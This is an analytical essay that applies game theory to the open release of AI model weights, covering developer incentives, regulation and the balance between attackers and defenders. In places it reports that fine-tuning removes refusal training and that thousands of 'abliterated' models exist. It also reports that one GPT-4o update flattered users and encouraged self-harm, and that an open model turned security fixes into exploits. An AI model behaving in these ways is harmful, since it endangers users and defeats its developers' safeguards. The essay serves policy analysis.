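# Does the open release of AI models benefit the world? A game-theoretic analysis

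## What open release is and how it can be analyzed as a game

Open release means publishing an AI model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and change it. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models were all released this way. Other developers keep the weights private and let people use the model over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude.

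Researchers have been asking which practice serves the world better since at least 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues) weighed the risks and benefits of publication against other ways of reaching the same goals. The question is hard partly because others react to a release. A rival may publish a model of its own, an attacker may drop a plan to steal a model that is now free, and a software company may use the model to find weaknesses in its own software before the attacker does. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose.

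### What a developer publishes

An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and training data, though people often use the term for any open-weight model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels of model release from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people can use it through an app, then other programs can reach it through an interface called an API, and then customers can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, while the provider keeps the weights. After that, the developer publishes the weights, and it can then add data and code, with or without limits on use. Llama is not fully open, because Meta supplies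 code for running the models but not for training them, and its licence restricts what users may do.

Standards for full openness have different requirements for training data. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires the code and information about the training data. The top class in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) requires the datasets themselves, while its lowest class requires only the weights, the model's architecture and some documentation. The difference matters to researchers who want to trace a bias to its origin, but it matters less to the argument about harm, because the weights and widely available software are enough to run and alter a model.

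### Copies that nobody can recall and safeguards that users can remove

With hosted access, people use a model that stays on its provider's computers. The provider sees the requests and can filter them, close an account or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

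So a developer that keeps its weights private can publish them later, but it can't undo their release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can still delete a model, which deters many casual misusers, though not someone determined enough to find another copy. Not everyone who can download a model can run it, either. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it.

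The other property is that users can remove safeguards. If a developer uses a separate filter to screen requests, a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of fine-tuning undoes this training. Efforts to make models forget dangerous knowledge are not much harder to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best of these methods. The report is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write it. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a label for versions that no longer refuse requests.

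Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data resists later tampering about ten times as well as defenses that developers add after training, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. However, users can still give a filtered model the missing information when they use it, and one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, had little effect.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users find wordings that get past them, and customers who are allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can weaken them. The provider can then fix the safeguards, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model. This lack of control also has benefits, because no company can withdraw a model that a hospital depends on, and a security analyst can switch off a safeguard that blocks legitimate work.

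### Players, moves and payoffs

A game has players, the moves available to each, and a payoff for each that depends on everyone's moves. Game-theoretic models of open release choose their players from those listed below, though few include all of them.

| Player | Main moves | What the player gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Sell hosted access, give selected defenders the model first, or publish the weights | Revenue and market position, less whatever share of the harm it has to pay for |
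| Lagging developer | Publish weights, imitate the leader, or undercut its prices | Users, reputation, a weaker leader |
| State | Fund, restrict or require release; control exports of chips | Security, industrial strength, independence from foreign suppliers |
| Defender | Obtain a model, find weaknesses, repair them | Attacks prevented, less the cost of the work |
| Sophisticated adversary | Steal, copy or build a comparable model, then attack | The value of successful attacks, less the cost of getting the model |
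| Opportunistic misuser | Use whatever capable model is cheap and easy to get, or give up | Small gains from fraud, abuse or vandalism |
| Ordinary user | Choose between hosted and open-weight models, or build on them | Usefulness, price, privacy |

Attackers take up two rows because withholding a model affects the two groups differently. A sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency, can get an adequate substitute elsewhere, so withholding at most delays it. An opportunistic misuser has almost no alternatives, so withholding may stop that person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that developers often don't state which attacker their safety tests assume, which makes the results hard to interpret. The two groups also interact, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered version, which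 people with no skill can then use.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose two developers both publish their models. Either one might lose its users to the other if it alone stopped publishing, even if both would earn more had both stayed closed. In that case, publishing is an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good outcome for the developers or anyone else.

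In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the others respond. Open release fits this form unusually well because a developer cannot take back a published model, and everyone else knows it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt et al., 2026) treats the laboratory as the first mover, which decides whether defenders get a new model before everyone else. Attackers and defenders then act with the access they have.

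A spillover is a benefit or cost of one player's action that falls on others. Welfare is total benefit minus total harm across everyone affected, and here the definitions vary from model to model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), welfare is the profit of the developers and of the firm that deploys their models, plus the value that consumers get beyond what they pay. That sum has no term for misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a wider one:

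welfare = discounted sum over time of (benefits − harms) − one-time loss from irreversibility

The discounting gives later effects less weight than earlier ones, and the last term stands for the expected cost of not being able to recall the weights. A private developer, by contrast, would maximize

payoff = profit − χ × total discounted harm

where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the fraction of the harm that the developer itself bears, through lawsuits or lost reputation, say. Benefits to other people appear in welfare and are missing from the developer's payoff, except so far as the developer can charge for them. Most of the harm is missing too whenever χ is small.

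### One developer, two sets of numbers

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge, and in which directions. A single developer chooses between offering hosted access and publishing its weights, and pays victims compensation equal to 5% of any harm. Compensation only transfers money, so it does not change welfare. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Case A: hosted | Case A: published | Case B: hosted | Case B: published |
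|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 40 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Benefit to users and defenders | 30 | 60 | 30 | 105 |
| Harm from misuse | 10 | 80 | 25 | 35 |
| Developer's payoff | 39.5 | 46 | 58.75 | 18.25 |
| Welfare | 60 | 30 | 65 | 90 |

In case A the developer might be a cloud company that earns more when many people build on its model. Publishing raises its payoff from 39.5 to 46, but it also gives opportunistic misusers access, so harm rises by 70 and welfare falls by half. In case B the developer earns its revenue from subscriptions, and dangerous users already have an adequate substitute for the model. Publishing would add only 10 to harm, while users and defenders who cannot get or afford hosted access would gain 75. The developer withholds the model, which leaves the world 25 worse off than if it had published.

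Commey describes how real companies' incentives can lead to both failures. A laboratory may withhold too much if it earns income from restricting access and ignores the defenders it shuts out. It may release too much if it wants to set a technical standard or turn a competitor's product into a commodity, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

The two cases need different remedies. In case A, making the developer pay for more than one-seventh of the harm would lead it to host the model instead of publishing it. In case B, making the developer pay for more of the harm would give it even more reason to withhold the model. It would publish if someone paid it more than 40.5 million. Users and defenders would gain 75 million from publication, so they could in principle pay this, but they are scattered and have no easy way to collect the money.

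### Marginal risk

The outcome of this example depends largely on the harm row, and its entries depend on what people could do even without an open release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "marginal risk" to this debate, defining it as the added risk from deliberate misuse of an open model, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. In the example, marginal risk is the difference between two columns of the harm row, which is 70 in case A and 10 in case B.

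Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat and the attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, lists existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defenses could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Applying the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made easy to produce on an ordinary laptop. The first judgment is now dated. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working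 attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

Marginal risk covers only part of the decision to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues say explicitly. Their framework can't weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and it leaves out the harm of not releasing. Analyzing release as a game also shows, more clearly than a checklist does, that the baseline for marginal risk consists of other players' past moves. Once one developer has published a capable model, the next can truthfully say that its own slightly better model adds little risk, and so can the one after that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that such small increments can add up to a large total even when each looks acceptable alone.

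### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on December 3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. The gap varies by skill and may be growing. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported an estimate that it could reach nine months if Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. The pattern is at least consistent with the payoffs above, since the leading company has the most subscription income to lose by publishing its weights. It also makes the choice of rules urgent. In July,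 more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

Arguments about those rules often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is what developers will do, which depends on their profits, their rivals and the share of harm they bear. Analysts can predict this by finding the game's equilibrium. The second is what would be best, which depends on benefits and harms to everyone, including people who have no move in the game. Commey's model addresses this question with an imagined planner who ranks the possible release policies by welfare. The third is what rules could bring developers' choices closer to what would be best. For this question, a rule's reach matters as much as its content. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of a future Chinese model, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing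 one it has already trained.

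## Models of why developers open their models and what users gain

Many companies publish their models, even though models are expensive to develop and competitors can take them as easily as customers can. In September 2026 RedMonk, a firm that analyzes the software industry, counted 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some way. Some developers have changed course. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and later published gpt-oss. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with Muse Spark, which it promised to open but had not opened by September.

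Economists and computer scientists have modeled a developer's choice to release its AI model openly. Their analyses differ mostly in the developer's assumed goal, which may be a lead over its rivals, profit from the AI model itself, or profit from something sold alongside it. None of them includes the harm from misuse. They can help predict who will release models openly and how prices and products will change, but they can't settle whether open release is good for the world.

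### A race in which only the lead counts

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats AI development as a race between labs, which may be companies or countries. Each lab chooses whether to open its model or keep it closed. When a lab opens its model, outsiders fix bugs and build extensions, and the lab's reputation improves, which helps it recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it.

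The game needs three kinds of numbers, all in units of scientific progress:

- dᵢ is the position lab i would reach if nobody opened anything.
- δᵢ is what lab i gains from the community when it opens.
- Δᵢⱼ is what lab j gains when lab i opens.

Write aᵢ = 1 if lab i opens and 0 if it stays closed. Then:

position of lab i = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + (sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over all other labs j)

payoff of lab i = position of lab i − position of its best rival

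The second line expresses the winner-takes-all assumption. A lab cares only about how far its model is ahead of or behind the best of the others, not how good it is in absolute terms.

Now suppose that lab i considers opening while everyone else's choice stays fixed. Its own position rises by δᵢ. Its best rival's position rises too. Opening pays if the first increase is larger than the second:

δᵢ > (best rival's position if lab i opens) − (best rival's position if lab i stays closed)

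If the same rival is best either way, the right-hand side is simply Δᵢⱼ for that one rival, and whatever the other labs gain drops out. For a lab at the back, the best rival is the leader. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that a leader learns little from a weaker lab's model, so a lab at the back gives away little that counts against it. For the leader, the best rival is the lab in second place, which may learn a great deal. (Two of the conditions printed in the paper have the subscripts of Δ the other way round, which would compare a lab's gain with what it receives from rivals. The definitions above require the comparison given here.)

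Take three labs at positions 10, 8 and 5, with invented gains:

| Lab | Position with everyone closed | Own gain from opening | Gain to A | Gain to B | Gain to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | – | 1.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |

Lab C opens because this raises its position from 5 to 6 and the leader's only from 10 to 10.3, so it trails by 4.3 instead of 5. Lab A stays closed because opening would raise its position to 11 but lift B's from 8 to 10, cutting A's lead from 2 to 1. Lab B also stays closed, by a small margin, because opening would raise its own position by 1 and the leader's by 1.2. Each lab's choice is best for it whatever the other two do, so the game's only Nash equilibrium is for C alone to open.

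The starting positions determine who the best rival is, and after that they cancel out. If A were at 60 instead of 10, its calculation would be the same and it would still refuse to open. So the prediction that leaders stay closed and laggards open rests on the assumption about who learns from whom, which Mladenovic and colleagues do not measure. The assumption is plausible in general, but a small lab could publish a training method that the leader, with far more computing power, puts to better use than the small lab can. In that case the laggard would do better to stay closed.

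Opening a model can also change which rival is strongest. Suppose that A's opening would give B only 0.5 but would give C 4.5, perhaps because C has plenty of computing power and lacks only know-how. C would rise from 5 to 9.5 and overtake B. A's lead would fall from 2 to 1.5, even though B, previously its closest rival, had gained little.

Mladenovic and colleagues also analyze a version in which labs can open partway, for instance by publishing weights without training data. In this altered example, A would open partway. Its lead over B grows slowly as it opens further, reaching 2.375 when A is three-quarters open and C catches up with B. Opening further would help C more than A, so A stops there. This would explain why developers often release some parts of a model and hold back others, although they also hold back training data for legal reasons unrelated to a race.

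If labs can open their models partially, there is always an equilibrium in which no lab randomizes its choice. If many labs must each choose between fully open and fully closed, deciding whether an equilibrium with some open labs exists is NP-hard, so no known fast method works for every large case. With three labs, one can check the eight combinations by hand, and the paper gives a formulation that standard software can solve for somewhat larger numbers of labs.

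The prediction fits the broad pattern of late 2026, with closed models in front and open-weight models some months behind. It also fits earlier empirical work by Habibi (2025), cited by Jamison and Yu (2026) in *Competing for the Future of AI*, which suggests that the incentive to publish declines as a model's quality approaches the frontier. However, a leader with a large subscription business would also stay closed if it cared only about revenue, so the pattern doesn't show that labs are racing for position. The race model also gives each lab a single choice, while OpenAI sells its strongest models and publishes a weaker one, and a weaker model may trail the frontier even when its developer doesn't.

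### Total progress as a measure of welfare

Mladenovic and colleagues ask when the labs' self-interested choices are also best for society. They define social welfare as total scientific progress, the sum of all the labs' positions. They state that an equilibrium maximizes this sum if and only if each lab opens its model exactly when its own gain is at least as large as the rise in its best rival's position.

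That claim doesn't survive their own definition. Adding up the positions gives:

total progress = (sum of all dᵢ) + (sum, over the labs that open, of δᵢ + everything their rivals gain)

If the gains are positive, each lab that opens its model adds to the total, so the total is highest when every lab opens. The paper's condition describes what self-interested labs do in equilibrium, and an equilibrium can meet it even when the total is far below its maximum.

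In the example, total progress is 23 when every lab stays closed and 24.8 in equilibrium, where only C opens. If A also opened, it would add 5 (1 for itself and 2 for each of the others), and B would add 3.7, bringing the total to 33.5. The equilibrium falls 8.7 short of that because A and B stay closed to protect their positions. In general, when spillovers are positive, an equilibrium maximizes total progress only if every lab opens.

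Mladenovic and colleagues defend their measure by noting that economists often define welfare as the sum of everyone's utility. But a lab's utility in this game is its lead, not its position, so with three labs the payoffs add up to the last lab's position minus the leader's. In the example, that sum is −4.3 in equilibrium and −3 when every lab is open, so the equilibrium is also worse on this measure.

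A more serious problem is that total progress does not account for misuse. If the units measure capability, some of which helps attackers, a lab that stays closed for selfish reasons may be preventing harm it never considered. The 8.7 units missing from the example are a loss only if it is better for more labs to have more capability. The game also leaves out users, since its only players are labs.

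The model is more useful for thinking about subsidies. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, which saves money that a lab could spend on research. In the game, this increases δᵢ for any lab that opens its model. A would open only if the increase exceeded 1, while B would need a little over 0.2. C already opens, so a benefit paid to every open model would go to C without changing its decision, and it wouldn't change the leader's decision unless it were large. Mladenovic and colleagues make the general point that such exemptions are granted without regard to labs' positions in the race.

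They also list things their model leaves out. It treats spillovers as independent, so what B learns from A doesn't depend on what B has already learned from C. It also assumes that every lab knows all the gains, including its rivals'. A real lab has to guess, and it may try to influence others' guesses by announcing that it will open its model.

### How large is the developer's own gain?

The argument depends on δ, the gain a developer gets back from publishing. Jamison and Yu tried to estimate something close to it. They combined Hugging Face data with information from model documentation and built a two-stage game in which model owners choose how open to be, and application developers then choose which model to adopt. Openness can attract adopters now. It can also improve the owner's next model, because the owner learns from the applications, fine-tuning data and usage patterns that outsiders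 produce.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. A company that looked only at current returns would therefore be less open than these companies are. They conclude that the long-run benefit, through better later models and more adopters, makes up the difference.

The less-than-half figure deserves more confidence than the explanation. Jamison and Yu set the costs of openness to match companies' choices, then calculate the long-run value by assuming those choices were optimal. If companies had another reason to publish, such as hurting a competitor or pleasing a government, the method would probably count it as long-run learning. Jamison and Yu also call the estimates preliminary, and their data cover only a short period because the market is so young.

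### Selling something else

The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate about open models. Economic models make this self-interest explicit. Several motives for opening a model do not depend on help from outsiders. The simplest applies to companies that earn their money from a complement, a product that people use together with the model, such as chips or cloud computing. When the model becomes cheaper, people buy more of the complement.

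Suppose a task needs both a model and cloud computing, two separate companies sell them, running costs are zero, and the number of tasks people buy equals 100 minus the combined price. If each company sets its best price given the other's, both charge 33.3, people buy 33.3 tasks, and each company earns about 1,111. Then the cloud company trains an equally good model and publishes it for free. The cloud company now charges 50 and earns 2,500, and people buy 50 tasks. The value that users get beyond what they pay rises from 556 to 1,250, while the company that sold the model earns nothing.

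The cloud company has two motives in this example. It sells more of its own product, and it takes over the margin that a rival used to earn, because users now pay nothing for the model and can pay more for the cloud. It would be willing to spend up to 1,389 on training and publishing. The combined gain to everyone, before that cost, is 972, because part of the cloud company's gain is money that the model seller loses. If training and publishing cost 1,200, the release is profitable and users are better off, but the combined total is lower than before. This is the opposite of the race model, in which labs publish too little.

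The example leaves out competition from other cloud companies, which can also host the published model. That competition would push down the price of hosting, so users would gain even more and the company that paid for the training would earn less. A company is better off if rivals cannot easily copy its complement. Leisten (2025), whose theoretical model Jamison and Yu summarize, finds that publishing can be the most profitable choice when complementary services such as hosting or business partnerships are profitable enough and outsiders' applications increase demand for them.

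Alibaba uses this arrangement, publishing its Qwen models and charging to run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen. The newsletter A Letter a Day predicts that the pattern will spread. It expects open models to take most of the volume, closed models to keep customers who need reliability or legal assurances, and profits to move to companies that run open models for others. As a precedent, it cites earlier free software, such as the MySQL database, around which companies built paid hosting services. Open models already account for 20% of use and 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

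### Publishing as a promise about future prices

A customer who builds a product around one company's model spends money on integration, testing and staff training. The company can then raise its prices, and the customer will stay as long as switching would cost more than the increase. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* describes more generally how switching costs tie customers to a seller and give it market power over them later.

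Suppose a model would be worth 100 to a company that must first spend 40 on setup. If one seller controls the model, it can charge close to 100 once the company has spent the 40, leaving the company almost 40 worse off. The company can foresee this, so it never adopts the model, and the seller earns nothing. A promise of low prices would solve the problem if customers believed it, but the seller would gain by breaking it once they had paid for setup.

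Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist in this position may profit from inviting competitors in. In second-sourcing, a manufacturer licenses another firm to make the same product, so that buyers have an alternative supplier. If rivals in the example will be able to supply the same model for 20, the customer expects to be left with 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, and the original seller can collect up to that amount at the start. The seller gives up its later power over prices but gains a customer it would not otherwise have had. Farrell and Gallini found that the commitment raises profits when setup costs are large, but that the monopolist can typically do as well without it when they are small.

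Publishing weights makes this commitment permanent. If the developer raises its hosting price, customers can switch to another host of the same model or run it themselves.

But the parallel is imperfect in two ways. First, Farrell and Gallini's monopolist benefits from competition that arrives after it has earned something from early customers. A developer that publishes its model on the first day lets other hosts compete at once, so it may have no time to earn anything first. Publishing an older model once its successor is on sale is closer to their case. Second, the promise covers only the version already published, so a customer who needs each new generation has no protection if the developer closes the next one, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

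Users may also gain less from the promise than a comparison of later prices suggests. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers who expect to have power over their customers later will compete hard to win them, with introductory offers and price wars. This early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition between compatible products. A closed provider may already have given customers, through cheap early access, some of what open weights would save them in later years.

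Published models also restrain other companies' prices. Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that the option to switch to open weights keeps the leading labs from raising prices sharply, especially for less demanding work. Developers get no reward for this benefit, so they would publish less often than users would like.

### Opening now or keeping the option

Even if all of these motives apply, a developer might do better to wait, because publication is permanent and the developer can't reconsider it later. In the theoretical part of the work that Jamison and Yu cite, Habibi treats the decision as a trade-off between faster growth of the technology and immediate returns from licensing or selling access.

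An example shows the value of waiting to publish. A developer earns 40 a year from hosted access. There is an even chance that within a year a rival will publish an adequate substitute, after which hosted access would earn only 5 a year. The developer could then publish its own model and still earn 20 a year from related services. If it waits, it expects to earn 40 in the first year and 30 in the second (half of 40 plus half of 20), a total of 70. If it publishes at once and earns 20 in the first year, it needs more than 50 in the second to come out ahead. Outside contributions and early customers would have to raise its earnings well above the 40 a year it makes from hosted access.

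A profitable developer that might publish its model one day usually shouldn't publish it yet, but the more likely a rival is to publish first, the less the developer loses by publishing early. If developers reason this way, releases will tend to follow other releases. Publishing immediately also makes sense for developers with small hosted businesses, a group that includes most laggards.

### When customers learn to use one model

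Another company usually adapts a model before the public uses it, a step the examples so far leave out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, in its version of November 2026, analyses the relationship between the two companies. A developer sells the use of its model to a deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, which adapts the model and offers an application to the public. In a second period a new developer, the entrant, offers a competing model at a low fee. Before that, the first developer, the incumbent, chooses a high or low fee and how open to make its model. Openness here covers everything public that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.

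If Q is the quality of the adapted application, which also determines how much people use it, the deployer's cost in the first period is:

cost of adapting = cQ² / (1 + η)

where η (the Greek letter eta) is openness and c sets the scale of costs. A more open model is cheaper to adapt, so the deployer adapts it more, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more fees. But some of what the incumbent has published, such as configurations and testing tools, also helps the deployer to adapt the entrant's model, and cuts that cost by the same factor of 1 + η.

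The deployer's experience has the opposite effect. The more it has used the incumbent's model, the better it knows the model's strengths and faults. This divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. If fees and openness are equal in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when kQ is at least η, meaning that its private experience is worth at least as much as the knowledge the incumbent made public.

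The incumbent then has three sensible strategies. In Harvest, it opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. In Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits its openness enough to make the deployer stay. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, which increases use and learning so much that it can be much more open and still keep the deployer. As learning gets stronger, the incumbent's best choice can move from Harvest to Defend to Dominate, so openness first falls and then rises.

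The table shows the model's predictions for a government requirement of full openness, calculated with the paper's formulas and the values from its own illustrations (high and low fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). Welfare is again the companies' profits plus users' gains, with nothing subtracted for misuse.

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy without a mandate | Fee | Openness | Welfare without a mandate | Welfare with a mandate |
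|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 58 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

Under the mandate the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so it charges the high fee while it can, and the result is the same in every row. In the Defend row, the mandate removes the limits on openness, the fee doesn't change, and welfare more than doubles. In the last row welfare falls, which the paper calls an openness trap. The incumbent was already almost fully open by choice, so the mandate adds very little openness, but it removes the incumbent's reason to charge the low fee, and the fee rises fivefold.

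The trap features prominently in the paper but is small at these values. It appears only when k is above roughly 0.257, and the analysis covers values up to 0.267. Even at the upper end, the loss is about 15, compared with gains of nearly 100 for a typical Defend case. These numbers are illustrative, and other values could make the trap larger or remove it. Whether a real mandate would help depends on k, which the paper proposes to measure by giving teams different amounts of prior experience with one model, setting them fresh tasks on that model and on another, and comparing their costs.

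That test would also show how much experience carries over from one model to another, which matters just as much. If most of it carries over, the incumbent has a harder time retaining the deployer, and the trap can disappear. The trap can also disappear if published material helps rivals less than the basic model assumes. When the entrant must decide whether to enter, a mandate can improve welfare by letting in a competitor that the incumbent would otherwise have kept out.

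Subsidies can backfire for a similar reason. In one of the paper's illustrations, the incumbent charges a fee of either 0.8 or 2.5, and the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use. For some values of k, the subsidy makes the incumbent switch from the low fee to the high one and become less open. The deployer's price net of the subsidy rises from 0.8 to 2.0, so it adapts the model less and users get a worse product. For other values of k, the same subsidy leads the incumbent to open fully, and both developers, the deployer and users all gain, before counting government spending.

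The paper's assumptions limit where these results apply. The competing models are about equally capable, so the analysis doesn't cover a deployer that needs the very best model and can get it from only one company. The results fit routine work better, where an open-weight model is already an adequate substitute. The deployer also considers only its current profit when it decides how much to adapt the model, whereas a careful company would also consider the risk of becoming dependent. The incumbent can choose between only two fees, the entrant always charges the low one, and neither developer can improve its underlying model.

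### Legal thresholds and exemptions

Governments rarely require openness and more often give advantages to models that count as open, so they have to define "open." The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation and disclosure duties, but not if their makers charge for them. Under Singapore's framework, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch, including the data.

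*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how developers are affected by where this line is drawn. A generalist owns a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist then adapts the model to a particular field, and the two bargain over how to split the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold on the same scale and a penalty for models below it. The penalty can be the cost of the paperwork that open models avoid.

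Openness shifts costs and revenue between the two companies. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to adapt, though the specialist has to pay more of the cost of running it. The generalist loses the fees it could have charged for closed access and gets a benefit to its reputation in return. Solving for the specialist's best choice gives:

improvement by the specialist = ω × [1 − s(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

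where ω (omega) is openness, s is the generalist's bargained share of revenue from closed access, and c is the cost of running the model for each unit of performance.

The model's starting performance doesn't appear in this formula, so the specialist adds the same amount to a weak model as to a strong one. But the generalist's cost of opening the model and the revenue it gives up both grow with starting performance. This is why Qiu and colleagues find that a rule's effect depends so much on how good the model already is.

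A rule can help both companies when the model is weak. In one case in the paper, the starting performance is 0.1, and without a rule the generalist keeps the model almost entirely closed. The generalist then gets 0.047 and the specialist gets 0.049. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5, with a penalty large enough to make the generalist comply, and the generalist's share is 80%, the paper's formulas give 0.061 for the generalist and 0.104 for the specialist. The companies could have reached a similar result on their own, but without the rule the generalist has no reason to bear the cost of opening.

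With a strong model, the same rule mainly moves money to the specialist, which improves the model further. Qiu and colleagues offer Meta as an example. It gave up licensing revenue by publishing Llama, which other developers used to build improved versions such as Vicuna and Alpaca. But the rule may lower the two companies' combined payoff. With a starting performance of 1, that payoff is about 0.98 without a rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the formulas give about 0.65, however the companies split the revenue. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on benefits to people outside the deal, which the formulas leave out.

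A badly chosen rule can also fail to make models more open. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the generalist withdraws the model from the market. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend penalties that vary with a model's performance.

This agrees with the race model in one practical respect, although the two have little else in common. A fixed exemption has the most effect on developers with weaker models, many of whom would have published anyway, and the least on the leaders. As models improve and closed access earns more, the same exemption will influence fewer of the leading developers.

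The EU's condition about charging for products could also weaken the exemption. Many developers publish because they can sell hosting or other services. If regulators count those sales as charging for the model, the exemption excludes some of the companies most willing to publish and is most useful to developers with no commercial plans. Qiu and colleagues did not model this condition. Their game has one generalist and one specialist, with no competing developers, and they assume that more openness and better performance are generally good. They note that a regulator would also have to consider the safety risks of more capable models.

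## Models of who gains more, attackers or defenders

Whether a release makes the world safer or more dangerous depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. A published model usually helps both, and several researchers have tried to work out which side gains more and under what conditions.

### When published knowledge helps defenders

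Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish the flaw. Supporters of open AI research have often defended it by comparing it to this practice. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the comparison holds. It covers published research in general, including ideas and code as well as model weights.

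Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Very capable attackers would often have discovered it themselves, and very weak ones can't apply it, so those in between gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what a developer publishes. A research paper helps skilled teams that lacked the idea, while model weights help people who could not have afforded the training. A tool that requires no expertise extends the zone down to people with almost no skill.

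Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but they also need a remedy that can reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet this requirement. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

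Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles flaws in locks more than flaws in software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognize each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software might detect the fake, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector they can obtain. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only effects on security, so publication could still be worthwhile for its economic and scientific benefits.

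How far the conclusion applies today depends on the kind of misuse. In 2020 the debate was mostly about fake text and voices. AI models now find large numbers of software flaws, and software is the field where the framework most favors publication. But unlike a published flaw, which a patch closes for good, a published model can keep finding new flaws for anyone who runs it.

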